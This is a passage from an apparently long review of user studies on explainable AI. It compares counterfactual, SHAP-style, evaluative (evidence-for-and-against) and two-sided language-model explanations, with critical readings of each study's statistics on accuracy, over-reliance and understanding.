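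The search also needs limits, or it will return impossible inputs. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) generated counterfactuals for house prices. They kept each house's postcode, energy efficiency and monument status fixed, and required at least one bathroom and 30 m² of living area.

In an invented example of the search, a model values a house at €100,000, plus €2,000 per square metre of living area and €600 per square metre of garden. A house with 120 m² of living area and 100 m² of garden is priced at €400,000, and the program has to find a similar house priced at €350,000 or less. It could take 25 m² off the living area or about 83 m² off the garden. If both features vary by 200 m² in the data and the distance is the sum of the changes, the house with the smaller living area is the nearest solution. Röber and colleagues call this a point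 counterfactual because it describes a single alternative house.

An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, and every combination of values within those ranges has to cross the threshold. Röber and colleagues made each range a tenth as wide as the feature's full range in the data, which would be 20 m² for both features here. Even the most expensive house within the ranges has to cross the threshold, so the counterfactual is further from the original house. The nearest solution is a living area of 72 to 92 m² with a garden of 90 to 110 m². At the top of both ranges, the price is €100,000 + €184,000 + €66,000, or exactly €350,000.

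If the average house has 110 m² of living area and 80 m² of garden, the three explanations of the same prediction look like this:

| Design | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Attribution output (SHAP) | Average prediction €368,000. Living area +€20,000, garden +€12,000. |
| Point counterfactual | With 95 m² of living area instead of 120 m², the AI would have predicted €350,000. |
| Interval counterfactual | With 72 to 92 m² of living area and 90 to 110 m² of garden, the AI would have predicted €350,000 or less. |

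A careful reader can work out from the point counterfactual that a square metre of living area is worth €2,000. The interval doesn't include enough information to work out this price, but it describes a whole group of cheaper houses. The SHAP scores explain how this house differs from the average one, so a reader who doesn't know the average sizes can't turn them into a price per square metre. The actual experiment used a random forest, whose predictions change in steps because it averages many decision trees. A price per square metre worked out from one counterfactual could therefore be wrong for other houses.

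### Single points and ranges

Röber and colleagues randomly assigned 236 people, recruited online, to four groups that received no explanation, SHAP scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Each participant was in only one group, although the abstract calls the design within-subjects, which would mean that everyone saw every kind of explanation. The researchers also randomly varied whether the explanation appeared as sentences, a table or a graphic, so that no type of explanation would benefit from a better display.

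The model used ten features of each house and explained about 77% of the variation in prices it had not seen before. Each participant went through three blocks of trials:

- For 20 houses, they saw the AI's prediction with its explanation and estimated the true price.
- For another 20 houses, they estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction without seeing either. They then saw the answers and the explanation.
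- For 30 houses, they chose whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. Larger errors lowered their chance of winning a gift card. In half of these trials, the researchers hid three of the ten features.

In the first block, people with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than people without an explanation, with an estimated reduction of 0.164 on a standardised scale. The estimated reductions for point counterfactuals (0.123, p = 0.079) and SHAP scores (0.097, p = 0.163) were not significant.

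Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so their comparisons do not support the conclusion in their abstract that intervals are clearly superior. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each comparison with the control group. If a comparison between two explanation groups is about as precise, the difference would have to reach roughly 0.14 to be significant, and intervals were ahead of SHAP by only 0.067.

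I would also hesitate to follow the paper in treating the smaller errors as evidence of understanding. Participants could see the AI's prediction when making their estimates, and generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed it. Someone who found the interval convincing and moved closer to the AI's figure would therefore have improved without learning how the model worked.

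The results from the other two blocks fit this interpretation. When participants predicted the AI's output, no group did significantly better than another, and the groups' estimates of the true price did not differ either. When participants could choose between the AI and themselves, the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group (p < 0.01), while the point and SHAP groups did not. This difference disappeared when some features were hidden, because all groups then chose the AI most of the time.

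More reliance probably improved accuracy here, since the AI usually made smaller errors. But the researchers did not vary the AI's quality, so the experiment cannot show whether interval counterfactuals would also lead people to trust a poor model. Every counterfactual described a house that the AI would have valued at 50,000 less, so none showed what would have made a house more expensive. This may have limited what participants could learn about the model.

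### Loan decisions and everyday questions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people, in six groups of 48, to accept or reject loan applications. One group worked without AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. The other four groups each saw this information and one type of explanation: SHAP scores, counterfactuals, similar past applications or an if-then rule. The experiment therefore compared counterfactuals directly with SHAP scores, a measure of feature importance.

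The SHAP group saw a bar chart with one bar for each of the 11 attributes. The counterfactual group saw a table of three altered versions of the application, with the changed values highlighted. These versions came from DiCE, a program that looks for counterfactuals that differ from each other as well as from the original. After eight practice cases with feedback, participants decided on eight more without feedback, and the AI was right about five of those.

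Participants rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP scores (p = 0.0152 after correction for multiple comparisons). These ratings measure perceived understanding. The display may partly explain the difference, because reading three rows of 11 values takes more work than reading 11 bars. But the group that saw similar past applications had almost the same kind of table, and its ratings were not significantly lower than those for SHAP.

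Decision accuracy did not differ significantly at Cau and Spano's strict threshold of p = 0.01, set because they were testing several hypotheses. The estimated benefits were almost the same, with increases in the log-odds of a correct decision of 0.39 for counterfactuals (p = 0.0149) and 0.34 for SHAP (p = 0.0349).

Cau and Spano nevertheless claim in their abstract that counterfactuals led to better overall accuracy. This claim comes from an unplanned analysis that separated correct AI advice from wrong advice. They conclude that counterfactuals made people follow correct advice more often, but also that they tended to lower accuracy when the advice was correct. These findings are hard to reconcile because, with only two possible decisions, people who follow correct advice more often must also get more of those cases right.

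The coefficients make more sense if the main effect on accuracy (+0.87) applies to cases with wrong advice, and the interaction (−0.84) is how much smaller that effect was when the advice was correct. Counterfactuals would then have helped people reject wrong advice and made almost no difference when it was correct. This reduction in over-reliance would be valuable, but each participant saw only three cases with wrong advice, and Cau and Spano report no direct test against SHAP on those cases.

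They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which people predicted whether offenders would reoffend, with the help of different explanations, including counterfactuals and feature contributions. For people with some knowledge of the subject, feature contributions met more of the researchers' criteria (understanding, awareness of the AI's uncertainty and appropriate trust).

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used written questions instead of tables. Their 286 participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about what those people would prefer or do. A virtual agent suggested answers and was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. One of the eight groups got no explanation. Another got a counterfactual explanation, which named the second most likely answer and described how the situation would have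 to change for that answer to be right. A third saw a relevance score for each feature of the situation.

The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and refined them in pilot studies, so the study tested the format at its best rather than an algorithm. Participants rated the explanations on 30 items, such as whether they could follow the agent's reasoning. Counterfactuals averaged 177 points, relevance scores 167 and no explanation 158. Counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation (p = 0.012), but Silva and colleagues report no significant difference between counterfactuals and relevance scores. A plain sentence naming the most relevant feature averaged 170, so counterfactuals may have scored well partly because they used ordinary language.

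Despite the higher ratings, Silva and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in accuracy, trust, or how often people followed the agent's suggestions, whether right or wrong.

### What people wrongly infer from an explanation

People can draw unsupported conclusions from an accurate explanation. For example, a counterfactual may mention only living area because that requires the smallest change, but readers could take this to mean that living area matters most to the model. In the house-price experiment, the researchers had fixed the postcode, so location could never appear as a change, however strongly it affected the price.

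Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured this problem with 200 people. Every participant saw four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted the risk of a disease from seven health measurements:

- a bar chart of feature importance
- a counterfactual in words, such as "Had your Glucose been 150 and BMI been 30", followed by a prediction of low risk
- a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary
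- the complete model, either as a decision tree or as an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One was about information in the explanation. The other sounded related, but the explanation gave no basis for judging it, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Correct about what it contained |
|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% |
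| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| Complete model | 50% |

Direct tests confirmed that people understood feature importance significantly better than counterfactuals. They also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand and less detailed. But people did significantly better with counterfactuals on the statements that they could not judge from the explanation, with 39% answering correctly. This is still poor, since guessing among three answers would give 33%.

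People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the feature-importance bar chart were significantly more confident in their answer than people who recognised that they could not tell. With counterfactuals, confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups.

These results do not establish that counterfactuals are harder to read but safer. Someone confused by a counterfactual may choose "cannot infer" for that reason, and this would count as a correct answer. Xuan and colleagues found little difference in how often more and less confident participants chose this option overall, but that check does not compare the four kinds of explanation. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been harder.

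The comparison also has limited relevance to SHAP and LIME because the bar chart showed how important each feature was to the model as a whole, but not whether it raised or lowered the risk. One unsupported conclusion was that a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. SHAP scores for an individual do show whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction, so they may cause different mistakes. Xuan and colleagues cite work by Chromik and colleagues in which people overestimated how much they had learned about a whole model from scores for single cases.

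### Altered X-rays instead of heatmaps

The clearest success for counterfactuals came from medical images. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) explained a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The program turns a patient's X-ray into a similar one that the classifier would put in the other class. If the classifier detected pneumonia, the user can compare the original with a version the classifier would label healthy.

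A simple search over pixels would not work well here, because tiny changes scattered across an image can alter a classifier's output without showing a person anything useful. Mertes and colleagues instead trained neural networks to translate between the two kinds of X-ray. One network, G, turns images of class X into images of class Y, and another, F, does the reverse. Two more networks try to tell the generated images from real ones, which pushes G and F to produce realistic results. Training also penalises the difference between an image and its double translation:

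‖F(G(x)) − x‖

This keeps G from changing more than it has to, since F could not otherwise restore the original.

A system trained only in this way would learn how healthy and diseased lungs differ in the data, but those differences would not necessarily explain the classifier, which may ignore some of them or make mistakes. Mertes and colleagues therefore added the classifier's decision to the training objective, so that G learns to produce images that the classifier assigns to the other class.

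A user study with people who were not medical experts compared counterfactual images with heatmaps from LIME and from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that traces a network's output back to the pixels that contributed to it. The counterfactual images led to significantly better mental models of how the system works. Participants were also more satisfied with these explanations, trusted the system more, felt more favourable emotions and had more confidence in their own ability. Many of the positive results for other designs did not come from direct comparisons with attribution outputs.

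Mertes and colleagues argue that heatmaps are poorly suited to this task. Pneumonia changes the texture of the lung in an X-ray, making parts of it look cloudy. A heatmap can mark the right part of the lung, but a person without medical training won't know what is wrong with it. The altered X-ray shows the same lung without the cloudiness. The result may therefore not extend to images in which the important feature is an object's location.

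*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) still uses *GANterfactual* as a baseline, alongside a newer method that uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many current image generators. More realistic images might make counterfactuals more useful, but they could also make it harder to notice when the program has changed something the classifier does not use.

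### Learning a rule from individual cases

Two other studies had no attribution output but help explain why counterfactuals so often fail to improve behaviour prediction. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested 127 people with a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units of alcohol drunk, duration of drinking, body weight, gender and whether the person had a full stomach.

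Each counterfactual came from changing one feature in steps until the app's answer changed. Weight changed by 15 kg at a time, duration by 15 minutes and alcohol by one unit, while gender and stomach-fullness switched to the other value. One group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit.

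Participants predicted the app's answer for 40 cases, receiving feedback and an explanation after each one, and then for 40 new cases without either. Across both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.003), but only by about four correct answers out of 80. The counterfactual and causal groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.245).

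The ratings were much further apart. People were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations (p = 0.002) and trusted the app more (p < 0.001). The counterfactual group's ratings did not differ significantly from the control group's, so people may have disliked the causal explanations rather than liked the counterfactuals. The causal explanations repeated a value that participants had already seen, whereas the counterfactuals provided a new one.

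Warren and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help because they make people consider more than one possibility. They cite eye-tracking research in which people looked at several pictures after hearing a counterfactual but only one after hearing a causal statement. Considering several possibilities also takes more effort, which could explain why participants in the loan and disease experiments found counterfactuals difficult.

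van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested explanations that combine a contrast with a counterfactual. A fictional system advised people with diabetes whether to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. The rule-based explanation gave the condition behind the advice and the condition under which the advice would have been different, such as a temperature above a certain level. The example-based explanation described two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been correct and one in which different advice had been correct. A control group got no explanation.

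The first experiment tested how well 45 people understood the system. After 18 practice cases, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it. Those who had read rules were significantly better at naming the factor than both other groups (p < 0.001), but neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions. People who had read rules also felt they understood the system better than the control group did (p = 0.001). But across all participants, perceived understanding had practically no correlation with the accuracy of their predictions (r = −0.007).

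The second experiment, with another 45 people, tested how explanations affected decisions. The system was right in two-thirds of cases, and participants had learned during practice that it could be wrong. Both rules (p = 0.049) and examples (p < 0.001) made people follow its advice more often than they did with no explanation. Their decisions did not become significantly more accurate, so some of the extra agreement was with wrong advice.

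Because the groups were small, the null results are only weak evidence against a benefit. If people varied as much as in the alcohol experiment, the standard error of a difference between two groups of 15 would be about 3 percentage points. A gain of almost 5 points, like the one Warren and colleagues found, would not have been statistically significant. The results are compatible with a small benefit but give little reason to expect a large one.

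Some participants told van der Waa and colleagues that they wanted to know why a rule existed and found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations. That difficulty is a basic limitation of explaining one case at a time. An explanation that John would have been under the limit with 3 units shows where the boundary lies only for someone of John's weight and gender who drank over the same period. To predict where it lies for Mary, people have to combine many such explanations into a general rule.

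### Why images succeeded and tables did not

This table lists the direct comparisons of counterfactual explanations with attribution outputs. It omits the studies by Warren and colleagues and by van der Waa and colleagues because they made no such comparison.

| Study | Input | Attribution output | Counterfactuals compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertes and colleagues | X-rays | LIME and LRP heatmaps | Better mental models, satisfaction and trust |
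| Röber and colleagues | House data | SHAP | No significant difference, for points or intervals |
| Cau and Spano | Loan data | SHAP | Rated harder to understand, no significant difference in accuracy |
| Silva and colleagues | Short texts | Relevance scores | No significant difference in ratings or accuracy |
| Xuan and colleagues | Health data | Importance for the whole model | Understood less well, but fewer unsupported conclusions |

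The most plausible explanation for this pattern is that counterfactuals add more when the attribution output leaves more out. For tabular data, a SHAP score already shows whether a feature raised or lowered the result. An applicant who reads that her debts took 6 points off her score knows that smaller debts would have helped, and a counterfactual adds only how much smaller they would need to be. A heatmap of a lung shows a location but not what would have to look different there, so a counterfactual image adds much more. Zhang and Lim's emotion-recognition experiment is broadly consistent with this explanation, since recordings with cues did significantly better than no explanation and the saliency map did not.

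This explanation rests mainly on one medical study with two classes, so it needs testing on other images. Participants may also have learned from the altered X-rays what pneumonia looks like, which would help them even if they learned nothing specific about the classifier. To separate these two kinds of learning, researchers could test whether people notice when a classifier relies on an irrelevant mark in the image.

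The evidence that ranges work better than single points is weaker. In the house-price experiment, only ranges beat the control group, but they did not significantly beat points. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Bove and colleagues in which showing several counterfactuals improved understanding and satisfaction, which supports the idea that people learn more from a set of alternatives than from one. But Cau and Spano also showed several counterfactuals, and their participants found them harder to understand than SHAP scores. A range may present many alternatives more compactly than a table with a row for each, although none of these studies compared the two.

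The kind of feature probably matters too. In the alcohol experiment, people predicted the app's answers more accurately when they had to consider gender or stomach-fullness than when they had to consider weight or duration. They also improved between the two phases only on the first two features. A feature with two values is easy to learn because a counterfactual that switches it covers the only other value. Weight took 36 values in the experiment and duration 60, so each counterfactual covered only a small part of the range.

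The pattern was much the same in all three groups, including the one without explanations, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals work better with categorical features. But it suggests that some experiments tested counterfactuals under difficult conditions. Röber and colleagues fixed the postcode, energy efficiency and monument status, which left mostly numerical features to change, and the example from Xuan and colleagues changed glucose and BMI. To test whether the choice of features explains the poor results with tabular data, researchers could give people counterfactuals or SHAP scores for both kinds of feature and then ask them to predict the model's output.

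## Giving evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations both start from the AI's answer, so they offer little help to someone who wants to know whether another answer is better. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people followed wrong advice just as often with a contrastive explanation as with a unilateral one. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed leaving out the recommendation. In this design, which Miller calls evaluative AI, the person picks a hypothesis, such as a possible diagnosis, and the system shows the evidence for and against it.

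In two experiments, people agreed with a wrong AI less often when they saw evidence on several sides and no recommendation. They also made less use of the AI when it was right.

### The argument for withholding the recommendation

Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the points for and against it, but never tells you what to do. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. Miller thinks that most AI decision support, with or without explanations, behaves like Bluster.

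The main argument is based on how people make difficult decisions. The philosopher Charles Peirce described abductive reasoning, in which a person notices something that needs explaining, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for or against each, and accepts the most plausible one until new evidence turns up. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found a similar pattern in expert decision makers, who use intuition to narrow the options to a few and then examine those one by one. Good decision makers look for evidence against an option as well as for it.

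A recommendation skips most of this process. It gives the person one hypothesis, which they may fixate on, and an explanation then adds a second problem. A doctor, for example, has to work out both what is wrong with the patient and why the software produced its diagnosis. Miller wants the software to help directly with the first problem. *Show me the evidence* (2026) similarly separates methods of reducing over-reliance that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves from those that help them judge how reliable the AI is.

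Miller illustrates the proposal with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights three of seven possible conditions as reasonably likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at melanoma in the same way.

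A contrastive explanation would instead start from the tool's own diagnosis. If the doctor asked "why not melanoma?", the tool would give the differences that favour carcinoma. Miller considers this a form of persuasion, because it offers no reasons why the rejected option might be right and no way to compare two options that the tool did not recommend. Evaluative AI can still use contrasts, such as the evidence for melanoma rather than a third condition, but the doctor chooses which two conditions to compare.

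The proposal is to show people evidence for and against each option and to hide the recommendation, and the psychological evidence supports the first change better than the second. In a study by Rudolph that Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show people negative evidence but a weaker reason to hide the recommendation, since a person could also treat the AI's answer as a first conclusion and test it.

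Miller intends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about. Miller also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence as well, and that weighing several options probably takes more effort than checking one.

### Weight of evidence

To build such a system, designers need a measure of how strongly each feature supports or opposes a hypothesis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the weight of evidence, an older statistical measure that other researchers had already adapted for explaining models. For a hypothesis h and a feature x, it is the logarithm of a ratio of two likelihoods:

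weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing the feature if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing it if one of the other hypotheses is true. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight opposes it, and zero means the feature makes no difference.

Take an invented house that is well built but more than 50 years old, and the hypothesis that its price is high:

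| Feature | Share of high-priced houses with it | Share of other houses with it | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well built | 60% | 20% | 3 | +1.10 |
| Over 50 years old | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Total | | | 0.75 | −0.29 |

The construction quality is evidence for a high price, and the age is slightly stronger evidence against it. If a third of all houses have a high price, the odds before looking at this one are 1 to 2, or 0.5. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%. Adding the weights is correct only if age and construction quality are unrelated, both among high-priced houses and among the others. Otherwise the total counts some information twice.

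The person can also overrule part of the evidence. A buyer who knows that the owner has completely renovated the house might ignore its age, which leaves odds of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. Le and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each weight by a number that the person chooses for the feature's importance. In their example, a doctor sees that the software has given a high weight to dense hair in a photograph of the skin, and sets the hair's importance to zero.

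A weight of evidence scores input features, so it is a kind of attribution output. The main difference from an ordinary LIME or SHAP chart is that people see scores for every hypothesis and no prediction.

### Estimating house prices without a recommendation

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people to judge whether 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six features of each house, including its age, location and quality of construction. They divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely each one was. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six, and randomly assigned participants to three groups:

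- The recommendation group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for that price.
- The explanation-only group saw the same weights, but neither the prediction nor the price the weights referred to.
- The evaluative group could select any of the three prices and see the weights for it, without a prediction.

The main measure was the Brier score, which accounts for participants' confidence. For each house it is (c − a)², where c is the likelihood a participant gave their chosen answer, from 0 to 1, and a is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Le and colleagues also measured under-reliance, the share of correct predictions that participants decided against.

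| Group | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 0.290 | 74% | 18% |
| Explanation only | 0.295 | 54% | 41% |
| Evaluative | 0.267 | 53% | 24% |

The evaluative group's Brier score was significantly better than those of the recommendation group (p = 0.016) and the explanation-only group (p = 0.003). These direct comparisons are evidence in favour of the design. However, the improvement is small, and all three groups were overconfident. A participant who always gave their chosen answer exactly 50 points would score 0.25, whether right or wrong, which is better than every group's average. Some of the evaluative group's advantage could also come from lower confidence in wrong answers rather than more right answers.

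Hiding the prediction and showing evidence for every option, the two halves of Miller's proposal, seem to have had different effects. Over-reliance fell by about 20 points in both groups that saw no prediction, probably because the prediction was hidden. Without a visible prediction, "over-reliance" means only that the participant happened to reach the model's wrong answer. Showing evidence for all three prices did not reduce over-reliance any further, but under-reliance was 17 points lower than in the explanation-only group. That group was a weak comparison, because its members had to guess which price the evidence supported, and they rated their tool significantly worse in every respect.

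No group in the experiment saw both the recommendation and evidence for all three prices, so the experiment can't show whether people benefit from the rest of the design only when the recommendation is removed.

Whether the evaluative design leads to better decisions also depends on how often the model is right. Compared with the recommendation group, the evaluative group agreed with wrong predictions 20.6 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones 6.6 points more often. If every wrong prediction people avoided became a right answer, and people behaved the same way with a better model, the two effects would cancel out when the model was right about 76% of the time. Above that, the recommendation would lead to more correct decisions. The true figure is probably lower, because there were three possible prices and some people who avoided the model's mistake must have made a different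 one. Le and colleagues tested a model that was right half the time, which favoured the evaluative design.

Miller expected the evaluative design to take more time and effort, but all groups took about 18 minutes, and the evaluative group did not find the task significantly harder than the recommendation group did. The evaluative group also did not feel significantly more in control, although control is one of Miller's main reasons for the design.

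In a second experiment, 95 new participants did the same task and explained each answer in writing. Those in the evaluative group referred to the model's evidence more often than the other participants did, and some noticed when two prices had equally strong support. For one house, though, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. The price was high, but everyone in the evaluative group chose medium. When the evidence is this one-sided, people can easily work out the hidden recommendation.

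In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) suggest building these systems on computational argumentation, which represents reasons as arguments that support or attack each other. They want people to be able to contest what the system presents, and they imagine several models with different sources and styles of reasoning debating the hypotheses. A second model might have countered the misleading evidence about that house, but this is a position paper and the idea still needs testing on users.

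### A language model that argues both sides

Weights of evidence come from a model's probabilities, but a language model can also write an argument for each side, including the false one. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this approach with 80 people, who each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players used Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool other players.

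The study had five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claims. The second also saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, while the third instead read a short ChatGPT explanation of why the claim was true or false. The fourth read two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth got both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the one-sided explanation. Si and colleagues call the paired texts a contrastive explanation, but "two-sided" describes them better because the texts do not explain why the AI chose one answer rather than another.

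The following table shows how often people judged the claims correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation gave the right answer:

| What people saw | One-sided explanation right | One-sided explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

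When ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was wrong, 35% of people's answers were correct. There were only two possible answers, so the other 65% agreed with ChatGPT. Among people who read both sides, that share fell to 44% (p = 0.009). But when the one-sided explanation was right, reading both sides lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points (p = 0.008).

Overall, two-sided explanations lost more right answers than they prevented mistakes, because ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was right for 78% of the claims. At that rate, the table's figures imply that participants would be correct about 76% of the time with one-sided explanations, close to the 74% that Si and colleagues measured, and 69% with two-sided ones. Two-sided explanations would give higher accuracy only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time. Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. With a more accurate model, two-sided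 explanations would lose more right answers and prevent fewer mistakes, so they would be a worse choice unless those mistakes were much more serious.

The loss occurred because people had to decide between two texts that could both sound convincing. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but just repeated that he was third when arguing for it, and some participants believed the argument in favour. When explaining their judgements, people most often compared the strength of the two arguments (42%). In another 27% of cases, both texts supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. This sometimes revealed the right answer, but a model that argued more skilfully for false claims would remove that clue.

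Two-sided explanations were not significantly better than the Wikipedia paragraphs either, whether the one-sided explanation was right or wrong. With 16 people per group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and one minute with the one-sided explanation.

### A null result, and signs that expertise matters

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from the design. In this preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. They saw 20 characteristics of each stranger, such as age, education and smoking. The evidence came from SHAP scores, which Kornowicz split into points for and against and presented as bar charts with a written summary. Participants could earn up to £6 extra for accurate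 estimates.

| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI, with evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The Brier scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.154). The evaluative group had the worst average, though, and its gap from the recommendation-only group is about three times the standard error implied by the reported figures. Comparing the best and worst of five groups exaggerates the gap, and Kornowicz's rank-based test gives less weight to a few very poor scores. Even so, there is no sign that the evaluative approach improved the scores. The evaluative group was also significantly slower than the groups with no AI or only a recommendation, though its participants did not report a higher mental workload.

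Unlike the house-price study, this experiment included a group that saw both the evidence and the recommendation. That group did no better than the group that saw only the evidence, so adding a recommendation did not appear to help people who already had the evidence, or to clearly harm them.

Several features of the task may explain why the results differ from those of Le and colleagues. The income model was right in 15 of 20 cases, or 75%, which is about the accuracy at which the gains and losses in the house-price experiment would cancel out. There were also only two hypotheses. Any evidence that a person earns more than the median is equally evidence against their earning less, so participants had no other options to explore. They essentially saw a SHAP chart without the prediction. Each participant also made only four estimates, which makes individual scores very noisy.

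Participants in the evaluative group also had to click to see the evidence. Only 57 of 91 opened both sides every time, which supports Miller's worry that people might ignore evidence as they ignore explanations. Participants without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics when describing how they had decided, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. Kornowicz suggests that people were leaving some of the thinking to the AI, which the design is meant to prevent.

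Miller based the proposal on studies of experts, whereas all three of these experiments tested members of the public. *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested a related design for medical diagnosis, in which clinicians see contrasting explanations and make the decision themselves, as a judge does after hearing opposing arguments. The design significantly improved the accuracy of experienced users on complex cases (p = 0.045), and confidence also rose. Less experienced users benefited less, possibly because the extra material overloaded them. This fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to weigh competing arguments about it. But the improvement is for one type of user on one type of case, and its p-value is just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

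*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes a study that could test this more directly, although the researchers were still collecting data at the time. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five cases with a single AI recommendation, then five more with two competing diagnoses. For some participants, one system presents both diagnoses, and for others, two systems each defend their own. The researchers also ask participants whether they feel the decisions are their own, and plan to analyse the results by clinical experience. Everyone sees the single recommendations first, so any improvement with competing diagnoses could come from practice. The comparison between one system and two avoids this problem because both groups see the competing diagnoses at the same stage.

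## Showing only the features a person would find relevant

A selective explanation includes a recommendation, unlike evaluative AI, but filters the reasons for it. Lai and colleagues tested this by fading some of the words that LIME highlights in film reviews. In one of their experiments, over-reliance fell and people still accepted nearly all the correct advice. But the filter drew on human judgements about which words matter, so people may have improved without understanding the model any better.

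### Three grounds for choosing a reason

The three criteria for selection that Lai and colleagues propose suit different purposes.

An explanation that selects features by relevance shows only those that matter for the person's task. Someone who wants to know whether a film review is favourable needs to see words such as "masterpiece" or "waste", but not "this" or "to". An auditor checking a model for racial bias would want to see race and anything that may stand in for it, such as a postcode.

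Selection by abnormality gives the reasons that would surprise the person. People explaining a car crash mention an unexpected lane change before an ordinary motorway speed. An engineer looking for faults in a model needs to see the features it should not be using, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined. A relevance filter would fade that word, so selecting by relevance can hide a feature that selecting by abnormality would show.

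*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* describes growing evidence that people name an abnormal cause when the outcome needed several causes together, but a normal cause when any one of them would have been enough.

Selecting features by changeability means putting first the ones a person can change. A rejected loan applicant can apply for credit less often but probably cannot raise their income by much, so the explanation should emphasise the number of credit applications. A search for the smallest counterfactual change does not favour changeable features by default.

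People also differ in what they can feasibly change. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose asking each person about this before the program searches for a suggestion. An applicant can rule out a feature or give it a weight w for how hard it is to change. The program looks for a change that would reverse the decision at the lowest total cost, w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, where each c is the standard cost of changing one feature. In experiments on data, without users, ruling out features made it harder to find realistic suggestions that would work. The weights caused fewer problems, but the program still sometimes recommended changing the features people least wanted to change. A small user study, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), suggests that such weights are worth collecting. Its 41 participants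 chose between suggested changes, and their choices closely matched the importance they gave to each feature.

### Predicting which words a person would keep

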